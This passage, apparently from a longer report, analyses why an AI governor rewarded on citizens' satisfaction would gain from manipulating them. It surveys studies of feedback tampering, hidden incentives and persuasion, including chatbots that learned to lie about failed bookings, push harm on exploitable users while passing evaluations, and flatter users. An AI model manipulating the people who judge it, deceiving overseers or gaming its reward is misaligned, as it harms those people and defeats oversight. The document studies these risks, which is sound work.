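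This example is closer than Bob's to what a governor might do. People who answer a survey on a scale of 0 to 10 have to decide what counts as a 6. If the governor taught everyone to answer 8 where they used to answer 6, it would gain two points per person without providing anything. This would work even if every citizen, both before and after being taught, would have preferred the governor not to do it.

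Some influence is welcome, however. Bob's missing values came from an example about Diana, whose AI personal trainer nudges her to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She does not want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of the system that converted Bob, although the two examples use the same numbers. Governments also persuade people to wear seat belts and boil dirty water. But real-time reward gives a governor no reason to prefer this kind of persuasion to the kind Bob got, so it will use whichever raises the score more.

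It is hard to write a rule that separates the two. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an informal research summary posted on an online forum, defines manipulation as influencing somebody's actions in a way that leaves them worse off by their own preferences. A commenter objected that this covers almost anything said to a group, since nearly every message leaves somebody worse off. Under that reading, a governor that warned eight billion people about a drought would be manipulating them, because the warning would ruin a few grain speculators. The definition also can't be applied to Bob until somebody decides which version of his preferences to use. It would work better in his case to test whether he would have rejected the method if he had understood it in advance, but the governor's score does not include such a test.

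### Looking further ahead

Carroll and colleagues proved that for a narrow class of cases, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. In these cases, there are finitely many states and actions, every action has a definite result, and the person has only two possible mental states. She starts in one, and a particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves her permanently to the other.

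The theorem compares the long-run average score per step that the system can earn from the changed person with the best long-run average it can earn without ever changing her. If the first is higher and the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes her.

The proof works because changing someone lowers the score only at the beginning, while the gain continues at every step, so a long enough horizon outweighs any initial objection, however strong. Bob's case falls outside the theorem, since he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. With the values in the table, the first showing scores 110 less than leaving him alone, and each later showing gains 90, so two later showings make up the loss. If he hated the first showing so much that it lowered the score by 9,000, the system would need about a hundred later ones.

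The theorem does not apply if the effect fades. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system must choose at the start whether to influence a person at every step or never. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving her alone gives 1 every time. Influence gives the higher total over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not over shorter or longer ones. People who come to resent a governor's propaganda might follow this pattern, and a governor that looked far enough ahead would then avoid it. Similarly, a clickbait headline gets a click today but loses the site some trust later, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

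A governor would therefore need a long horizon to detect the harm in some bad policies, but the same horizon would make other bad policies worthwhile to it. If it looked far enough ahead to see the farmers' wells emptying the aquifer, it could also count enough later satisfaction to justify the effort of changing what a whole generation expects from its taps.

Over thirty years, the governor might not need to change anyone's mind. Children who grow up with one bath a week have never wanted a daily one. Bob's first score of −100 reflects the preferences he had before the system influenced him, but a child has no earlier adult self who could object. Her parents might object on her behalf, but real-time reward would count their dissatisfaction only while they lived. A governor that ran the schools could make the transition this way with little loss of reward, and nobody could identify a particular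 day when it had manipulated anyone.

### Following the arrows

Bob's example shows that influence can raise a system's score, but it requires exact numbers, which nobody would have for a planet. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a test that requires no numbers. The test uses a causal influence diagram, which has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else that matters. Solid arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects, and dotted arrows show what information is available for each decision.

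The system can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. Otherwise, either the system cannot affect it or it cannot affect the score. For a governor that citizens judge, the diagram would include these two paths:

decision → water supply → citizens' satisfaction → score

decision → schools and broadcasts → citizens' expectations → citizens' satisfaction → score

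The builders want the governor to use the first path. But citizens' expectations lie on the second, so the governor may also have an incentive to control those expectations. That incentive would disappear if the builders could remove any one arrow from the second path and no other path ran through people's expectations.

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means that one thing can affect another, and the real effect may be nil. Perhaps no broadcast could change how people feel about dry taps, for example. Proving that a governor would gain by changing people requires something like the scores in Bob's example.

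The builders might try to escape the problem by replacing citizens' answers with water meters. The path would then run from the decision to the water supply, the meter readings and the score, with nobody's opinion on it. But people also use water, so there would be another path:

decision → schools and broadcasts → citizens' expectations → water use → water supply → meter readings → score

Expectations are back in the diagram, so the governor would gain by teaching people to want less water, much as it would gain by making them easier to predict. Almost anything a government can measure depends partly on what people do, even if it leaves out their opinions. The meters would still be an improvement, because a governor scored on citizens' answers gains if people wrongly believe they have plenty of water, while one scored on accurate meter readings gains from that belief only if it changes how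 much they use.

The governor's incentives also depend on how it uses people's answers. Everitt and colleagues point out that if something affects a system's reward only through the system's own later decisions, the system's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Suppose the governor runs a survey to find out which districts lack water, but its score comes from the meters. The answers then affect its score only by helping it decide where to send repair crews, so it has an incentive to make them accurate. If the answers also counted towards its score, it would have an incentive to make them favourable too. A single annual survey used for both purposes gives it both incentives.

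A governor that kept learning its objective from citizens could also change that objective by influencing their feedback. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for interference with the feedback that trains a reward. They imagine a system that is supposed to learn whether people want rocks or diamonds and finds that it can score more by avoiding correction. If rocks were easier to find, for example, it could score more by letting people continue to approve of rocks by mistake. Similarly, a governor might find it easier to fill reservoirs than to fix pipes, and so gain by convincing citizens that they had wanted full reservoirs all along.

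### When persuasion costs less than water

Because a governor has limited resources, it would choose persuasion over service only where persuasion used fewer of them, which depends partly on how many people it governs. In an invented example, serving people takes 2 units of resources per person every year. A method of lasting persuasion that leaves people just as satisfied without the service takes 8 billion units to develop and a one-time 1 unit per person to use. For N people, persuasion therefore takes 8 billion ÷ N + 1 units per person. Dividing that by 2 gives the number of years after which service would have used the same amount.

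| People governed | Cost of persuasion per person | Years until it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80,001 | About 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 4.5 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 1 |

The mayor of a town of 100,000 and the governor of the planet would both score higher if people were easier to please, so they have the same kind of incentive to change people. But the mayor could never recover the cost of developing a method for doing so, which the planetary governor would recover in a year.

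These figures depend on some generous assumptions. One method might not work on everybody. If each of eight regions with a billion people needed its own, at 8 billion each, the cost would go back up to 9 per head and the payback time to 4.5 years. The persuasion might also wear off. If it lasted only three years, the governor would have to spend the 1 per person again but not develop the method again, so with a billion people the payback time would rise only from 4.5 years to 5.

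Some services also become more economical as the population grows. Inventing a cheaper way to desalinate seawater, for instance, costs the same whether a thousand people drink the water or eight billion do. The same reasoning applies to anything that costs a lot to develop but little per person, which includes vaccines and better pumps as well as persuasion. Governing the whole planet therefore makes persuasion affordable, but not necessarily the governor's cheapest option.

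Bodily needs also limit what persuasion can do. It could make people content without a daily bath, but no broadcast can stop them needing to drink. A governor would probably use both methods, supplying whatever was cheap and changing people's minds about the rest. The people who cost the most to serve would then be the most attractive targets for persuasion. If piping water to a mountain village costs 40 per person a year, and the governor has already developed its method, the 1 it spends on persuading a villager to do without pays for itself in about nine days. People with rare diseases or severe disabilities might be targets for the same reason.

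### What the argument needs

Russell's conclusion applies to a powerful system only if its score depends on people's states of mind, there is some way to change those states, and the system's search can find it. Changing people must also produce a net increase in the score.

Some objectives don't meet the first requirement. A system that deflects asteroids and is scored on how far they miss the Earth would gain little by changing what the public wants. But that is an administrator's job, and a governor's objective would have to cover far more of life. The builders could also score the governor by what people wanted on the day it took power, which would remove the direct reward for changing them later but cause other problems.

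A governor would also have nothing to gain from changing people if everyone were already fully satisfied. This might happen with drinking water in a rich country, but it is unlikely where people want incompatible things, as the villagers and the city's residents do over the dam. The governor would have a particularly strong incentive to use persuasion in such disagreements, because it could satisfy both sides only by changing what one of them wants.

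An adviser that recommends sluice settings can do little to change people, but a governor would control schools, broadcasting and the wording of every public notice. The theorem assumes an effective method of influence, so experiments are needed to find out how well any real method would work.

It would also be hard to measure how much a governor had influenced people. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the system does nothing and people's views develop as they otherwise would. This baseline is fairly easy to imagine for a chatbot, but for a governor that runs every school, doing nothing might mean closing the schools or keeping last year's lessons, and either would shape what children come to want. Carroll and colleagues recognise that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and they think this calls for more caution about influence.

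The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find. A governor that compared only a few familiar plans could miss mass persuasion. Training can also limit the search. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system cannot carry out a form of influence during training if that influence takes more steps than the training horizon. But a governor that searched widely enough to find a better irrigation schedule might also find that people complain less after certain broadcasts.

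### Nobody has to intend it

The argument doesn't require a scheming system, though the word "manipulate" suggests one. The system in Bob's example is not hostile to him, since it earns points only when he approves. Conspiracy theories happen to be the content that moves him into a state where he gives higher scores, and the system doesn't need to hold any view about them.

The system also does not have to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues show this with a video recommender that predicts, for each video it could show next, how much longer the viewer will keep watching in that session. It shows the video with the longest prediction, without comparing sequences of videos. Its makers repeatedly retrain it on what viewers watched and deploy each new version. Some videos make people want more of what the recommender tends to show. Viewers keep watching for longer after seeing them, so the next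 version predicts longer viewing for those videos. If the predictions become accurate enough, the recommender ends up behaving the same way as a system that planned the whole session in advance.

Carroll and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because accurate predictions are hard to get and viewers' habits change for other reasons. Still, a governor could easily work this way. Suppose it predicts how satisfied each province will be over the next ten years under each available policy, and picks the policy that scores highest. One province broadcasts a popular drama about a frugal family, and satisfaction with the water supply rises there. The next version of the governor predicts higher satisfaction wherever the drama is on, so it broadcasts the drama everywhere. An inspector looking for a plan to lower people's expectations would not find one, because the governor chose the policy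 using only a table of predictions.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar point by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that "competence often precedes comprehension". An orchid attracts male bees by resembling a female, without understanding what a bee is. They leave open whether a system would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit the people who judge it or a simpler process would be enough.

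People can also change as a side effect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast, exciting clips, which may shorten people's attention spans over time. Carroll and colleagues count such effects as incentives for influence if every policy that best achieves the system's objective leaves people different from how they would otherwise have been. Even a system that earned points only for acting at random would have such an incentive if its random actions changed people. Everitt and colleagues' test is narrower and covers only changes that help to raise the score.

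The narrower idea is more useful for judging a governor. Any government changes people by accident, for example when a new road changes the villages along it, and those changes could make people more or less demanding. But scoring a governor on satisfaction keeps pushing it to make people easier to satisfy for as long as it keeps learning.

A governor may have a reason not to persuade everybody, because it would lose the information about what people had wanted that it needs to serve them well. But a commenter on *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* suggests that this protection weakens as the number of people grows. If people's preferences are similar, a system can learn them from a limited number of people it has not manipulated, and it then loses little information by manipulating the others. A governor might learn all it needed from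 a million people and persuade the remaining billions.

The same summary includes a theorem that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and what it makes her do does not depend on what she wants, then her behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences. Even if the manipulator never uses this power, her behaviour is uninformative to observers who cannot tell whether she is being manipulated. No real governor would have such complete control, so its citizens' answers would still carry some information. For water, an auditor could also ignore the answers and check the taps. That is much harder for schooling or companionship, because how much is enough depends largely on what people have learned to want.

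## What experiments show about AI systems influencing people

The case against scoring an AI governor on people's satisfaction assumes that the system would find ways to change people and that those ways would work. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though on toy models, chatbots and news feeds rather than on governments. Either assumption could hold without the other, because a system could learn to manipulate people but do it badly, and a chatbot can be very persuasive because somebody told it to be, without any training that rewards manipulation. If people returned to their old opinions within a month, even a very persuasive governor would have to keep persuading them.

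### When a system discovers that it can change people

Like a governor making forecasts, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates what makes a learning system start using the second method. A system can have an incentive to change people without acting on it, because nothing in its training connects an action now with a better score later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and built small tests to see what would reveal it.

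In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating resembles changing people because the loss comes before the benefit. The agents were trained to maximize only the current round's score, and under ordinary training they almost never learned to cooperate.

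The researchers then added an outer layer called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but the outer layer copied agents that had been cooperating because their past cooperation had raised their scores. With a different learning method and no outer layer, the agent settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

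Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Each article at the top of the page made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the article used the site less. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The readership usually ended up as a single type of reader. The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence about real readers. But it shows that changing the training method can make a recommender alter its readers more, even if its measure of success stays the same. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so tests on weaker ones would not have revealed it.

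The builders of an AI governor could easily make the same change. Suppose they tried twenty versions in twenty provinces, and each year replaced the versions whose citizens were least satisfied with copies of the versions whose citizens were most satisfied. Even if each version planned only a month ahead, versions that had made people easier to please would still spread.

### Two users in a hundred

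The agents in these tests were tiny. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same kind of behaviour in a chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

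In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another scenario, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt somebody, and the chatbot learned to provide it. The original chatbot's behavior was almost entirely harmless, but harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training.

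Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues next made only a small share of users do so, while the rest gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their worst ideas and gave everyone else proper advice. The result also held when the researchers no longer described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent, which could have made them too easy to spot.

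Two per cent of the world's population is about 160 million people, yet an inspector who interviewed 50 citizens at random would have a better than one-in-three chance of meeting none of them. Standard tests would not have helped in the experiment either. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the retrained chatbot scored no worse than the original on published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to win their approval).

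The researchers also had a version of the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. An inspector could therefore read a governing AI's reasoning, find sincere-sounding concern for the public throughout, and learn little about why the AI chose a policy.

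The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers decided what the simulated ones would reward, so the 2 per cent figure shows how few exploitable people are enough, not how many exist. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, which found similar though milder effects when real people judged the answers. In their own experiments, Williams's team found the same pattern in several Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model. But they could not confirm that training a model to look further ahead makes manipulation worse, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two steps did. These are early results on models that are weak by current standards, and a better training method might give a different answer.

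### The chatbot that agreed with everyone

A few months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

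OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

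This is good evidence that a satisfaction score can mislead a well-resourced company even when its own staff have doubts. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment with only the ratings removed. Flattery is also different from changing what people want. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan gives its author something he already enjoys, although the praise may make him more attached to the plan.

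In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret. But Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons implies that it could also reward lasting changes in people, since a person who has permanently lowered her standards will be satisfied for years.

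### Arguing with a machine

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI can change the minds of people who disagree with it, in experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The discussions covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In the typical set-up, the AI moved people about 9 points towards its side compared with a control group.

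The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.
- A second model could predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the person's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a far larger commercial model achieved.
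- Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points on average.

The last result is mildly reassuring, because people often fear that an AI will use personal data to find each individual's weak spot. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models only the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. A governing AI would have everyone's medical, school and tax records, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much those would add to its persuasiveness.

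The more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims false.

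When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. A governor trained only to persuade would then have no particular reason to lie, but it would also have no reason to correct its mistakes.

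### Champions, canvassers and a pound coin

Moving somebody 9 points means little without knowing what a person could do. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had good reasons to try hard. The most persuasive people in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed British political issues:

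| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
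| AI | Instructions to argue from information | About 13 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters how each of their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

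The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no connection with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

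This advantage might be smaller in spoken or face-to-face conversation, because a machine cannot usefully talk five times as fast as a person. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a friend or a family doctor might do better. Their results are therefore strong evidence about persuasion by text from a stranger, which is what most people would receive if they wrote to an AI governor about, for example, a water bill.

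The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to give away money, not just change a rating. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least when no more than £1 is at stake. People might resist more if the AI asked them for a larger sacrifice.

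People may resist persuasion more on subjects where they already have firm opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on more than 2,000 people in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her. That is well below the shifts other experiments found on policy issues, although the experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

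### What is left after ten months

These effects faded. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the 2026 study, the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

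A governor could not rely on one conversation, then, but it could talk to people again. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds 10 points, and that 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect just after a conversation would level off where

x = 10 + 0.4x

which gives x ≈ 16.7 points. Just before each new conversation it would be 6.7. If the effect really shrank by 60 per cent every month, only 1 per cent would remain after five months, yet in the 2026 study about a seventh remained after five to ten. The fading therefore seems to slow down, and a monthly conversation might achieve more than this calculation suggests.

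Repeated conversations might also achieve less than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that the tenth works as well as the first. People could get bored, stop hearing new arguments, or start to resent the attention. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Until somebody answers it, the measured decay is the best evidence that persuading people takes continual effort, which would mean more work for a governor.

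### From one person to a population

An AI governor could influence more people by choosing what they see than by persuading them one at a time. *Constructive Alignment* argues that digital platforms spread preferences less by direct persuasion than by arranging who encounters what. It cites an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and cooperation increased across the whole group. Such influence can be useful, for example in getting neighbouring farms to share water.

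The best-known test of this kind of influence is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014). For one week in January 2012, they changed the Facebook feeds of 689,003 users, who did not know about the experiment. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. The first group used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

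The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. If word use followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user with a normal feed would have used more positive words than one with the altered feed 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the feed had made no difference. The researchers correctly argued that even tiny effects can change a great many messages on a network of that size, but the effect on each person was still tiny, and people's choice of words is only a rough guide to how they feel.

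*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but the change had no significant effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

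*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests how ranking could matter despite this null result. The researchers randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made some of people's opinions more conservative, including their views on the war in Ukraine. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

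The difference may come from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow more conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after the ranking stopped. If so, an experiment that only switches the ranking off would find no effect, because the influence would persist through the accounts users had chosen to follow. If an AI governor influenced people this way, turning it off might not undo the effect, and an audit that compared people before and after the shutdown would miss it.

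### A persuader without competitors

An AI governor could reach people more often than the persuaders in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a machine unless they were paid. But people would come to a governor anyway, to enrol a child in school or report a leak. It could add a few persuasive sentences to every reply, and it would have data on which sentences had worked on the previous million people.

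An AI system could also test far more changes than any researcher. If each adjustment to the news moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, and the effects of fifty adjustments added up, the total would be one standard deviation. Nobody has shown that small effects accumulate like this, and some would probably overlap or cancel out. But a system that kept whichever adjustments raised its score would not have to predict which ones would add up.

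The biggest difference between the experiments and a world with one governor is that participants could hear rival views. They heard one side for a quarter of an hour and then went back to friends, newspapers and political parties that might say the opposite. The follow-up surveys cannot show how much of the AI's effect faded because people heard other arguments and how much faded because they forgot. If other arguments were the main reason, the effect would last longer under a governor that controlled the schools and the broadcasts. But people who know that every source answers to the same authority may discount all of them. Participants in the 2026 study had no such reason for suspicion because they did not know that their partner was a machine.

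The experiments also measured opinions over months in adults who had already formed their expectations. They provide little evidence of how far a governing AI could change how much water people consider enough, particularly if it ran their schools. No ethical experiment could give one AI control of everything a child hears.

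## Whether the incentive to manipulate can be designed out

An AI governor scored on people's satisfaction can raise its score by changing the people, because the changed people judge the results. Its builders could try to remove this incentive by changing who judges, how far ahead the AI plans, or which of its effects count toward its score.

### Letting the first day decide

Suppose the builders record what everyone wants on the day the governor takes power, and judge everything it does afterwards by that record. Carroll and colleagues call this "initial reward". In their model of people who can change, the total is

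R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so the person as she was at the start, θ₀, judges every step. This protects Bob, who starts out hating conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points each time it shows him one, and his later enthusiasm earns it nothing. A governor that taught a city to bathe once a week would gain nothing either, because the record would still show people wanting a daily bath.

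But initial reward protects whatever preferences people start with, including bad ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on the first day, the system scores highest by keeping him one, or by converting him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In another of their examples, a person cooking with a robot in a video game starts out caring only about delivering soup, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot scored on her initial tastes would block her from putting an onion in the pot. A governor scored on what farming families wanted might similarly keep their children from spending a summer in the city.

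Lock-in matters more for a government than for a game because a government lasts for generations. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people form their core values early in life and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. After a century, the governor would be carrying out the wishes of people who had nearly all died. The builders could repeat the survey every ten years, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this may not help, because a person whom the system has kept unchanged may ask to stay that way.

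Initial reward, which scores outcomes by people's original preferences, can even give a system an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. An AI assistant scores well by pushing him into it. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps pushing because only his earlier opinion counts. Likewise, a population could demand a drastic water-saving programme on the first day, and an AI scored on that demand could keep the programme going for fifty years while it made them miserable.

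### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared initial reward with seven other notions of what an aligned system should aim for when people change.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards changing her |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
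| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Cannot help her improve on that, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm |
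| Privileged reward | One version of her that the builders consider correct | The builders have to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious about whose opinion counts. A policy passes only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system at all:

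EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the total score that the person would expect to give in mental state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Some influence is therefore possible, as long as no version the person could become would object to it. But Bob in his usual state objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone. Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, has the same scores as Bob, so the trainer cannot nudge her to exercise.

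Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies under each of the eight notions in five small examples and judged whether those policies were acceptable. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never led to a policy that the researchers considered clearly bad. The best policies did nothing in all five examples under the first notion and in four under the second. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

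The examples prove that each of the eight notions can fail, but they don't show how often, or that nobody could devise a better one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But a friend who misjudges what Bob wants affects only Bob. The cautious notions also work badly for a governor. An app can do nothing without leaving its user worse off, but if a government does nothing during a drought, people go thirsty. And if every version of each of eight billion people had to approve, almost any tax or dam would be rejected.

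### Looking less far ahead

The builders could instead shorten the optimisation horizon. Converting Bob lowers the score at first and produces a gain only from the third step, so a system that looks one or two steps ahead would not convert him. A governor that counted only this month's satisfaction would have no reason to spend years lowering a generation's expectations.

The governor would still have other reasons to mislead people. Suppose it could falsely announce that a water shortage is nearly over. Satisfaction rises by 3 points this month, then falls by 1 point in each of the next five months as people realise the announcement was false. The governor loses 2 points over six months, but with a one-month horizon it gains 3, so it makes the announcement. A longer horizon would remove this incentive, as it would for clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender with a longer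 horizon may also learn to make users addicted.

No planning horizon removes the incentive to manipulate in every case. In a deliberately contrived example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing a person earns 1 point at every step. Leaving her alone earns slightly more than 0 at the first step, then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence therefore earns the higher total when the horizon is an odd number of steps, and leaving her alone does when it is even.

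An AI with a short horizon would also govern less well. For example, it would not build a reservoir that takes ten years to fill. It also might not stay short-sighted, because builders who regularly replaced its least popular versions could bring back the incentive for long-term influence, as experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest.

### Giving no credit for changed minds

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) notes that different training methods can produce different causal diagrams, so builders can look for a method that lacks a harmful incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes such a method for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences, where it is hard to write a good reward and easy to cause harm on purpose.

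When a path-specific objective calculates a governor's score, it cuts the path that runs through citizens' expectations. It uses the real effect of an action on everything else, but replaces people's expectations with those they would have had under some default action:

score of action a = U(water supply under a, expectations under the default)

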